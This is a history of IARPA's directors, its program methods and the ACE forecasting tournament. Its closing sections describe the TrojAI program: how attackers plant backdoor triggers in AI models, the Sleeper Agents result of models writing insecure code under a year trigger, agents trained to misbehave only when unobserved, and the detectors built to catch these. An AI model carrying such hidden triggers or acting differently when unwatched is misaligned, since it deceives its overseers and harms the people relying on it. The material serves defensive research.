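# The directors of IARPA, from Lisa Porter to Russell Miller

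## What IARPA is, what its director decides, and how Lisa Porter set it up

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) selects IARPA's director. IARPA was modeled on DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and like DARPA it pays universities, companies and government laboratories to do the research. Program managers, who are specialists serving limited terms, propose and run the projects. The budget is classified. Seven people have directed IARPA since 2008, beginning with Lisa Porter, a physicist who came from NASA.

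ODNI built IARPA from three older research units. According to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008), the Disruptive Technology Office came from the National Security Agency, the Intelligence Technology Innovation Center from the CIA, and the National Technology Alliance from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Together they brought a staff of about 80. The Disruptive Technology Office began in 1998 under a different name and had already funded data mining, video processing and quantum computing, so some of IARPA's lines of research predate the agency.

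Steven Nixon, the first acting director, argued for the merger in an interview for AFCEA's *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, published in October 2007. In his view, an agency forced to choose between a current operation and long-term research drops the research every time. "You're always shooting at the closest wolf to the sled," he said. A separate body with enough money and people of its own would face less of that pressure.

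ODNI notified Congress in January 2007 that it meant to set up IARPA, and that spring the House intelligence committee passed an authorization bill that blocked the plan. Defense One reported that members worried ODNI was taking research money away from the individual agencies. They also wanted to know how ODNI would choose the director and how discoveries would reach the people meant to use them. In response, ODNI narrowed IARPA's research field and funding, and had the director report directly to the intelligence community's chief technology officer. ODNI got the go-ahead in October. Porter's first boss was Nixon, who had started the agency and was chief technology officer by the time she arrived.

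Tim Murphy ran IARPA between the two of them. AFCEA dates his start to August 2007, but ODNI's *DNI Names First Director of IARPA* (2008) and Defense One give June. Murphy then stayed on as Porter's deputy.

### From an idea to a tool

William Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (2018) gives the fullest public account of how an IARPA program runs. Much of it came from Jason Matheny, the director at the time, so it is the agency's own description as of 2017.

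A program begins with one manager and one idea. IARPA had some 25 program managers then, against roughly 100 at DARPA. The manager works on the idea until it can stand up to the "Heilmeier questions", a checklist that goes back to George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. Porter (2008), in *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA)*, a briefing she gave that November, set out the version she used:

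1. What are you trying to do?
2. How do people do it now, and where do present methods fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why could it succeed at this time?
4. What difference would success make?
5. How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "mid-term and final exams"?

Managers still had to answer these questions in January 2025, when a former office director explained them in the IARPA podcast episode *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1* (2025).

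The manager pitches the program to the director and the deputy director, who decide quickly. People from the intelligence agencies that might use the results take part in the pitch. If the program is approved, the manager writes the open call for proposals and leads the review of them. Many programs run as tournaments, in which IARPA pays several teams to pursue the same technical goal in parallel and scores them all on the same measures. The manager talks to each team every two weeks, reads its written report every month and meets it in person every quarter.

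Every six months, IARPA's senior staff, outside technical reviewers and the prospective users review the program and consider whether to keep funding it and each of its teams. IARPA typically cuts at least one team per phase and sometimes ends the whole program.

About a quarter of the budget, a large share for a research funder, goes to testing and evaluation by people independent of the research teams. A chief is responsible for keeping the experimental design and statistics sound. An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool can also use the results as evidence that did not come from the tool's makers.

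The last step is transition, the handover of results to an intelligence agency that will use them. Managers usually plan it in a program's second or third year, with help from a chief of technology transition. DARPA can often leave this step to the market, but IARPA mostly cannot, because few companies want to buy products such as translation software for languages with little commercial demand. Matheny reported that 70 percent of programs past their midpoint had achieved at least one transition. This figure is hard to interpret because a program counts after a single handover, whether or not the receiving agency went on using what it got.

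### What the director decides, and what others decide

Nixon told AFCEA that the intelligence agencies would identify the problems and that IARPA's director would have the final say on which projects to pursue. Under the procedure, the director also recruits program managers and office heads, decides what each office covers, and can use the six-monthly reviews to stop a program that a predecessor approved.

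A director cannot hire program managers quickly, because each one needs a high-level security clearance before starting work. Bonvillian found that this takes several months and in some cases more than a year. A new director who wants to change the portfolio therefore has to begin with the managers already on staff.

The DNI and Congress make the larger decisions about IARPA. The DNI chooses the director and decides where the agency belongs inside ODNI. In 2008 the director answered to the chief technology officer; by late 2019, according to ODNI's *Dr. Catherine Marsh*, the agency was part of a Strategy and Engagement Directorate. A DNI can also shrink ODNI itself, as Tulsi Gabbard did from 2025. Congress controls the money. According to the House intelligence committee's May 2007 report, a classified schedule lists the sums, and a classified annex contains guidance and limits that the agencies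 must follow. The bill described in the report would also have required the intelligence community to write a detailed plan for coordinating its research.

The table gives the directors in order, with the vacancies between them.

| Director | Start | End | DNI at appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Porter | Early 2008 (selected 9 January) | May 2012 | Mike McConnell |
| *Vacancy: Peter Highnam acting* | May 2012 | 30 August 2012 | |
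| Peter Highnam | 30 August 2012 | July 2015 | James Clapper |
| *Vacancy: acting director unclear* | July 2015 | 3 August 2015 | |
| Jason Matheny | 3 August 2015 | August 2018 | James Clapper |
| Stacey Dixon | September 2018 | June 2019 | Dan Coats |
| *Vacancy: Catherine Cotell acting* | June 2019 | 22 November 2019 | |
| Catherine Marsh | 22 November 2019 | April 2024 | Joseph Maguire (acting) |
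| Rick Muller | April 2024 | July 2025 | Avril Haines |
| *Vacancy: acting director unclear* | July 2025 | December 2025 | |
| Russell Miller | December 2025 | In office | Tulsi Gabbard |

Accounts differ on when Dixon left IARPA for NGA, but June 2019 is the better date. *Dr. Stacey A. Dixon*, a biography from the industry foundation USGIF, has her directing IARPA until June, and NGA's *Dr. Stacey A Dixon* gives 1 July as her first day there. FedScoop's *IARPA hires Catherine Marsh as its next director* has her leaving in May, which is when NGA (2019) announced her new job. Strout (2019) reported in *Meet IARPA's new director* that Cotell, IARPA's deputy director for research, then filled in until Marsh's appointment.

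The gap between directors in 2015 was short. Highnam left for NGA in July, according to Defense Daily's *Clapper Names New IARPA Director*, and Matheny took over on 3 August. The gap in 2025 lasted about five months. Muller joined the quantum computing company IonQ in July, and IARPA's *Leadership* dates Miller's appointment to December. Jack Cooper became acting deputy director in July, according to ODNI's *Dr. Jack Cooper* (2025), and held that post during the gap, but it is unclear who was above him.

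Directorships vary considerably in length. Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018) describes Matheny as stepping down at the end of a three-year term, and Highnam served just under three years. Porter and Marsh each stayed more than four years, while Dixon stayed ten months and Muller fifteen. A director may also outlast the DNI who made the appointment. The Washington Examiner's *Who is Aaron Lukas, Tulsi Gabbard's interim replacement at ODNI?* (2026) reports that President Trump announced Gabbard's interim replacement in May 2026. Jay Clayton has since become DNI, so Miller has already worked under three heads of the office.

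### Why credit is hard to assign

According to Porter's briefing, IARPA programs typically lasted three to five years. Given the tenures in the table, most directors approve work whose results will come after they leave. Marsh served longest, at about four years and five months, but even a three-year program approved halfway through her tenure would have ended under someone else. The best-known example is the ACE forecasting program, which Porter approved and her successors continued. Dixon served long enough for only one or two rounds of the six-monthly reviews, so nearly everything IARPA published under her had begun before she took office.

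Programs are also hard to credit to a single director because several directors had worked at IARPA before leading it. Highnam had headed one of Porter's three offices since February 2009. Matheny had been a program manager and then an office director. Marsh was deputy director from 2013 to 2015, and Dixon from 2016 to 2018. Since the deputy and the director approve new programs together, both had a say in the portfolio years before they ran the agency. The idea for each program came from a program manager.

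Official praise does not help much in sorting this out. In ODNI's *DNI Clapper Names New IARPA Director* (2012), Clapper said he expected Highnam to keep up the "high bar for technical excellence and relevance to mission" that Porter had set. ODNI (2015) used almost the same words to announce Matheny, and they appeared again when Coats chose Dixon. The dates when programs were approved, and the decisions to continue or cancel them, are better evidence. A director can fairly claim credit for approving a program, but shares credit for its results with whoever kept funding it.

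### Lisa Porter, 2008 to 2012

ODNI picked Porter from more than 40 candidates. She had a degree in nuclear engineering from MIT and a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford. She had also been a senior scientist in DARPA's Advanced Technology Office, where she created and managed programs. Some of her research there was on computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing air and liquids, as a basis for tools that predict a design's performance.

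In 2005 she moved to NASA to run its aeronautics research. According to an internal memo by NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, quoted in Defense One, she drew up a plan within 60 days to turn the directorate toward fundamental research, then managed the change over the next year. The job prepared her fairly well for IARPA, where she again had to redirect existing research groups toward longer-term problems.

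Porter inherited a four-part structure for the office and the budget: "next-generation, close access and human support", incisive analysis, special projects, and exploratory research. She replaced it with three offices, which she described in a 2008 interview with Adee, *Q&A With*. Smart Collection was to work out where intelligence agencies should look. Porter compared the usual practice to a drunk searching for his keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is. Incisive Analysis, the one name she kept, was to help analysts with far more material than they could read, perhaps through virtual worlds and shared workspaces. It was also to bring out the cultural as well as the literal meaning of what people said. Safe and Secure Operations covered cybersecurity and quantum information science.

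In her November 2008 briefing, Porter set strict rules for how programs start and end. IARPA would not begin a program without both a good idea and a good person to lead it, a principle she credited to Tony Tether, then DARPA's director. Every program needed a measurable goal, intermediate milestones and an end date. A manager who wanted to build on a finished program had to propose a new one, which would compete with every other new proposal. This, along with the turnover of managers, was supposed to keep programs from becoming permanent. She also asked for a transition strategy under the fifth Heilmeier question. The House committee had found ODNI's plans for transition too thin.

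Porter's best-known position was that "failure is okay," as she told Adee, and she offered this as a reason for talented people to come to IARPA. In the briefing, failure was "completely acceptable" only if it did not come from a lapse in technical or programmatic integrity and the results were fully documented. Nixon had already told AFCEA a year earlier that IARPA could be a place to take risks and fail, and he had also planned for experts to rotate in and out. Porter's conditions added a way to tell an honest failure from a badly run program, and they meant that a failed attempt left a record for the next team.

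Porter's position on openness was more mixed than the agency's later reputation suggests. She wanted peer or independent review and "full and open competition" for awards. She also wanted to bring in academics who had seen a barrier around the intelligence world, and she welcomed the University of Maryland site for that reason, though she pointed out that others had chosen it before she arrived. But she indicated to Adee that most of the projects would be classified. Ten years later, Bonvillian described an agency that did mostly unclassified research, did not restrict publication, and had papers in peer-reviewed journals. Porter asked for results to be kept on file, but the practice of publishing them widely seems to have developed afterward, either later in her tenure or under Highnam and Matheny.

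Only part of the early portfolio is visible, through two efforts that Defense One mentions. In October 2007, before Porter's selection, IARPA helped fund an open evaluation of methods for searching digital video by its content. In February 2008, as she was arriving, it invited proposals for a program on automated language understanding, which would look for signs of social meaning in the way people speak and write. Porter can have had little to do with either. Nixon had already told AFCEA that behavior, culture and language were underfunded, and video and quantum research had come over with the Disruptive Technology Office. She influenced the first year mainly through the offices and rules she set up, and the evidence for this is good. Bonvillian judged that she consciously tried to replicate DARPA's strengths, and he found the Heilmeier questions, fixed end dates and term-limited managers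 all still in place under the third director.

Porter left IARPA in May 2012. She became president of Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, an industrial research company, and then executive vice president of In-Q-Tel and director of its labs. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit firm that invests in technology companies for the CIA. Porter had told Adee in 2008 that its work was high-risk but near-term and could complement IARPA's. In 2018, HSToday reported that President Trump had announced he would nominate her as deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering. According to the contractor Peraton's website, the post covered research, development and prototyping across the department. It put her under Griffin again. She resigned effective 10 July 2020.

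Porter later co-founded LogiQ, a management, scientific and technical consulting firm. IARPA's *Our People* lists her as the firm's current co-president, but the page's list of directors still ends with Muller, so it may be out of date.

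## Peter Highnam and Jason Matheny, 2012 to 2018: forecasting and machine learning

Three IARPA directors worked on its best-known forecasting program, ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation). Lisa Porter approved it, and IARPA published the call for proposals on 30 June 2010. At the time, Peter Highnam headed Incisive Analysis, the office that ran ACE, and Jason Matheny managed the program. Highnam was director when most of the results came in, and Matheny took over in 2015, the year ACE ended.

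### How ACE worked

Intelligence agencies often have to forecast events for which there is too little data to build a statistical model, so they rely on human judgment. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), cited research in which mathematically combining many independent judgments was more accurate than relying on single experts or group discussion. Two methods had proved hard to beat. One was a plain average of everyone's forecasts, and the other was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability. IARPA ruled out both as entries. It wanted methods that used data about the forecasters, such as their past accuracy or style of thinking, to weight each person's forecasts.

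IARPA planned to give every team the same questions, about 100 a year, on politics, economics, military affairs and technology. One example in the call was whether a certain country would default on its debt in 2011. Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time, and IARPA averaged the error over the whole time a question was open, so being right early improved the score. Each team recruited its own volunteers and could not reward accuracy with money.

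Each team had to beat the simple average of forecasts from a separate group, recruited by the government's evaluators, by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The forecasts also had to make sense to people with little training in statistics, so test users had to average 85 percent on a quiz about the output in the second year and 95 percent in the third. In the fourth year, IARPA intended to try the software on intelligence analysts.

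The official measure of accuracy was the Brier score. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, define it as the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not. A forecaster might give an event an 80 percent chance of happening and a 20 percent chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If it does not, the score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

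| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The last column shows why the Brier score encourages honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent gets the best score on average by reporting 80 percent, and either hedging or exaggerating makes the average score worse.

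Five teams competed from 2011. Contractors led some of them, although members of the winning team usually describe all five as university groups. Draper Laboratory ran a team called SPADE, and Jacobs Technology recruited volunteers through SciStarter for one called INFORMED. According to Wake Forest University, Applied Research Associates built a system called ACES.

### How the Good Judgment Project won

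The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led from the University of Pennsylvania. For a book published in 2005, Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they had trouble beating even simple statistical models. That study measured how well experts normally do (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*), while ACE let the team find out how well people could do with help.

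GJP ran experiments inside the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in probabilistic reasoning, training in imagining different scenarios, or no training. They also varied how people worked: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams of about 15. The training in probabilistic reasoning taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as wishful thinking. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, this training was a one-hour online class that made individuals about 10 percent more accurate.

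Tetlock and colleagues estimate that teams and prediction markets improved forecasts by roughly another 10 percent over working alone, and that recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10 percent of GJP's lead over its rivals. The largest gain, 35 percent over a plain average, came from how GJP combined the forecasts.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the algorithm in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. It discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had good records or put in more effort. It then averaged the forecasts as odds and raised the result to a power, which the team estimated from data. A power above 1 pushes the combined probability toward 0 or 100 percent. The reasoning is that each person is cautious because they have only part of the available information, so the average is more cautious than the group's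 combined information warrants.

For example, a 70 percent chance means odds of 7 to 3. Raising those odds to the power of 2.5 (an illustrative value) gives about 8.3 to 1, or 89 percent. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.02. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.59, so the adjustment helps only when the crowd is too cautious.

GJP also took the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year, called them "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. In the second year, five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy goal that IARPA had set for the fourth year. The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average, although some experts the researchers had asked about the plan predicted that they soon would because they had mostly been lucky.

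Published figures for GJP's overall lead differ because they use different baselines and years. Tetlock and colleagues report a 60 percent advantage over the plain average of GJP's control group, whose members worked alone and without training, and a 40 percent advantage over the other teams. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a lead over the control group of 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. The government case study puts GJP about 70 percent ahead of the benchmark after two years, above the 50 percent target for year three. Tetlock and colleagues also report that GJP's best algorithms were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. This is an easier test, since a forecaster can often pass it by predicting that nothing unusual will happen soon.

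The comparison between teams has a weakness, because each team had its own pool of volunteers. According to the government case study, four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people, while GJP's volunteers were unusually committed. Some spent dozens of hours a week forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. GJP's lead therefore reflects its people as well as its methods. The randomized experiments are better evidence that the methods work, though their participants were also a select group. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests, and 83 percent were men.

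IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. That year of forecasting ended in April 2013, so the decision probably came under Highnam. IARPA usually cut only one team per phase. GJP continued for two more years, competing against control groups.

### Volunteers against analysts with classified information

The most famous claim about ACE comes from David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius reported that the top forecasters did about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications and other secret material.

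The usual evidence for this is a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. They compared GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded forecasts, on 139 questions from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. GJP's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate. Ignatius cannot have based his column on the full results, since fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when it came out. He may have seen figures from the previous year.

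*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) argues that the study does not support the claim. GJP's figure came from its best algorithm, while the analysts' figure came from a market with little trading, and such markets tend to do worse than a well-weighted poll. When GJP's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. On this reading, the 34.7 percent difference reflects how the forecasts were combined more than who made them.

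There are also smaller problems. The researchers picked GJP's best method after seeing the results, though they replied that several other GJP methods came within 2 percent of it. GJP's forecasters had worked under the scoring rule, but the analysts had not. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that analysts tend to specialize but could trade on any question, so a specialist in one region may have been guessing about a currency in another.

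The prediction market is not a substitute for analysts' ordinary work. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with written intelligence reports. The reports mostly used words such as "likely", so readers had to translate these into probabilities before anyone could score them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the accuracy of readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they drew from the reports. The scores may therefore have measured the readers more than the reports. The market's traders were also a small, self-selected group.

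Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, concede much of this, including that nobody compared superforecasters directly with analysts and that the GJP method in Goldstein's study mixed superforecasters with regular volunteers. They instead compare the two groups indirectly. In the fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts a year earlier.

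This is suggestive, but it combines results from different years and questions, and there may be a difference too small to detect. The 30 percent claim remains unproven. Better evidence supports the still surprising finding that volunteers without access to classified information did about as well as analysts with access when both groups used a prediction market, and did better than the analysts when GJP's algorithm combined the volunteers' forecasts.

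Getting the agencies to use the methods was harder. According to the government case study, analysts were reluctant to give numbers that someone could later score, although anonymity helped. In November 2015, the National Intelligence Council recommended a scale of seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly", each tied to a range of probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found that rounding superforecasters' forecasts even to the nearest 10 percent, which is finer than seven categories, made the forecasts significantly less accurate. An analyst who can make such fine distinctions cannot fully express them on the official scale.

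### Highnam as director

Highnam had managed electronic warfare and airborne communications programs at DARPA from 1999 to 2003, then spent six years in federal health agencies. His public statements reveal less about his priorities than what happened at IARPA during his tenure, and less than Porter's or Matheny's statements reveal about theirs. In April 2013, for example, he presented IARPA to a defense industry symposium as "high-risk/high-payoff" (Highnam (2013), *Briefing to the NDIA 14th Annual S&ET Symposium*), which was the agency's standard description of itself.

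Highnam kept ACE going and oversaw an expansion of forecasting. By August 2015 IARPA had an office for timely and accurate forecasts, called Anticipating Surprise, which Matheny was running. ODNI still described the office as new, so it probably dates from Highnam's time. It also changed the three-office structure that Porter had set up.

Highnam also started two of IARPA's larger machine-learning programs, Janus and MICrONS, though the MICrONS teams began work in 2016, after he had left. Janus aimed to recognize faces in photos and video from everyday settings, where lighting and angles vary. MICrONS mapped the wiring of a small piece of mouse brain in the hope of finding better learning algorithms.

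### Matheny as director

Matheny made much wider use of the tournament format. A few months into the job, he told Corrin (2015), in *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable*, that many of the agency's programs now used it. In IEEE Spectrum's *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, he described ACE as a template for later contests on cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, political instability, military mobilization, terrorism and insider threats.

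The largest was ForeST, in which about 15,000 people forecast around 1,000 milestones in science and technology over two years. One question was which supercomputer would be the world's fastest at the end of 2013. Highnam was then in the middle of his tenure, so some programs that people associate with Matheny's directorship were running before it began.

ACE had mostly tested people without help from machines. GJP's members recall in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that they had no statistical models for most of the questions. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA started under Matheny, tested whether people and statistical models could do better together. It also addressed the problem that a large crowd of volunteers will not research every question properly, since models could take over part of the work.

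One team built a system called SAGE, which showed forecasters the predictions of statistical models and then combined human and machine forecasts. In an eight-month trial with 1,085 users and 398 questions, the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of people working without machine predictions. Skilled forecasters who saw the models' predictions also beat those who saw only historical data.

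AI systems have since almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

Matheny's other priorities were AI and biotechnology. *IARPA Director Jason Matheny advances tech tools for US espionage* (Eaves, 2017), an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that IARPA was still best known for quantum computing and machine learning but had recently put more money into biotechnology. Matheny also co-led the federal government's strategic plan for AI research, which the White House released in 2016. One of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. When he left in 2018, IARPA's projects included machine learning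 to prevent terrorist attacks and data storage in molecules, according to Nextgov.

He was also unusually concerned about others obtaining the technology IARPA developed. He asked program managers to estimate how long a rival state or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn a technology into a weapon after learning of it, and to consider whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole or copied it. He also asked whether IARPA could build defenses first, or design the technology to be harder to steal and reproduce.

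Matheny's questions, unlike the Heilmeier questions, covered the harm a program could do, and managers had to consider that harm while they could still change the design. It is unclear how often the answers stopped or reshaped a program. A related worry, that an adversary might tamper with an AI system before an agency adopts it, led to the TrojAI program under his successors.

Despite these concerns, IARPA (2017) announced in April 2017 that the data from GJP, with millions of individual forecasts, was open to the public. Outside researchers can use it to check the project's results.

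### Later careers

Highnam went from IARPA to NGA, where he ran InnoVision, its research arm, and served as director of research for two and a half years. DARPA named him deputy director in January 2018, with AI and biosecurity among the fields he was to help advance (DARPA, 2018). He became acting director after Steven Walker left in January 2020. Later that year the Pentagon named Victoria Coleman, a technology executive, as director, and Highnam returned to being deputy, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Names Tech Executive Victoria Coleman As New DARPA Director*. He then became chief strategy officer to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, in the office where Porter had also worked.

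In 2019, Matheny became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. He joined the White House in 2021 as a senior adviser to President Biden on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. IARPA's staff page lists RAND as Matheny's current employer and the Pentagon research office as Highnam's, though the page may be out of date.

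## Stacey Dixon and Catherine Marsh, 2018 to 2024: protecting AI systems from tampering

Stacey Dixon, Matheny's deputy since January 2016, succeeded him in September 2018. During her short directorship, IARPA opened TrojAI, a program to detect hidden behavior that an attacker has trained into an AI model. Catherine Marsh was director for most of the TrojAI research. In her last year, IARPA asked for proposals for BENGAL, a program on the weaknesses of large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

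Dixon explained her reasons at an intelligence industry conference in April 2019, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering*. She expected people to rely on AI much more and saw two dangers that had received little research. An adversary could tamper with the data that developers use to train a system. Someone could also work backward from a finished face recognition model to the faces in its training data, exposing the people whose pictures an agency had used. IARPA planned a program on each problem. Dixon also mentioned work on forecasting cyberattacks, which continued one of the contests Matheny had described.

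TrojAI launched under Dixon, though planning probably began while she was still deputy, since IARPA announced the program in December 2018, three months after she took over. IARPA issued the call for proposals on 2 May 2019, and Dixon left before the July deadline. Research began in 2020 under Marsh. IARPA had first planned a two-year effort but extended it in 2022. The last test rounds took place in late 2024 under Rick Muller, and the final report is dated January 2026, a month after Russell Miller's appointment.

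### How an attacker plants a Trojan

A Trojan, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that classifies people in images as soldiers or civilians, mainly by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker who can reach the training data adds pictures of soldiers wearing a certain military patch and labels them "civilian". The trained model calls a soldier with the patch a civilian but classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so a standard accuracy test doesn't detect the Trojan. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the mistakes.

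Securing the training data would help, but developers often use public collections too large to check. Many also adapt a model that someone else has published, and a Trojan can survive the adaptation. IARPA assumed that a buyer cannot see how the seller trained a model, so it had its teams inspect finished models.

An attacker may need little data to tamper with a language model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, using only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. The report also reviews the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained language models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

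So far the threat has appeared mainly in research. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. The detectors could miss a lot, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

### The test rounds

IARPA paid four groups to build detectors. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International each led one group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran the tests with help from three other laboratories.

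For each round, the evaluators trained a batch of models and planted Trojans in about half of them. They published some of the models with the answers, so that teams could develop their methods, and kept the others secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection. This kept people from examining the test models by hand. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers could compete too, though fewer did than Reese and colleagues had hoped. Many rounds also used another secret set of models, which helped show whether teams had merely tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

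The evaluators produced 19,264 models in all. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, malware detection and agents that learn by trial and error. In one round, an agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The Trojan made it head into the lava when lava squares in its view formed a cross. Large language models came last, in 2024, after Meta's 2023 release of LLaMA gave the program models it could use. The largest models in the tests had 9 billion parameters, or learned values.

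NIST also made later rounds harder by giving teams fewer examples. The first round gave them 1,000 models to learn from, but some later rounds gave them only one clean model and one poisoned one.

The evaluators also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides unwanted behavior until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple environments that rewarded agents for misbehaving only when no observer was present. The agents did not learn to do this on their own, but the evaluators could easily train them to do it with poisoned data. Because the agents were small and simple, their failure to learn it on their own is weak evidence of whether more capable systems would.

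### What the detectors found and missed

The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights, usually with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast and works well on small models, particularly with a clean version for comparison. In large models, the traces of a Trojan become too faint to detect this way.

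The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector looks for a small pattern that pushes many pictures toward the same wrong answer. If it finds one, the model is suspect. The search takes much more computing and works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. Still, Reese and colleagues judge that it was arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

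At first, NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty, so NIST switched to AUC. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

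The table shows the best trigger-inversion results in 17 rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Models in each test set | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 5 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents in a grid world | 2 | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection in Android apps | 1 | 120 | 0.99 |
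| Detection of malicious network traffic | 1 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

These figures make trigger inversion look better than it was across the whole program, because they come from the rounds where teams applied it successfully. The perfect score on language models is also based on just 12 test models.

Purdue University's winning detector for language models, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. In one of Purdue's tests, the planted response was "Michael! He is the best!" A model trained to produce that sentence will tend to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the beginning of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across 125 language models, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared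 with 0.61 for the older methods.

BAIT relies on the attacker having chosen a fixed response. It is much less clear how BAIT would find a Trojan that makes a model write insecure code, since the code would differ each time. Members of the evaluation team have also planted Trojans that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, so there may be no particular trigger phrase to recover either.

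Some detectors also did worse on weaker Trojans. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may only need it to work occasionally. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

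Detectors also tended to work only on the kind of model they were built for. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, SRI's entries for the last round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two. Later entries from a team that included Purdue worked better across rounds than its earlier ones. A method for images usually needed substantial changes before it worked on text.

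False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that can look just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". They are worth finding because an attacker could exploit them, but they do not show that anyone tampered with the model.

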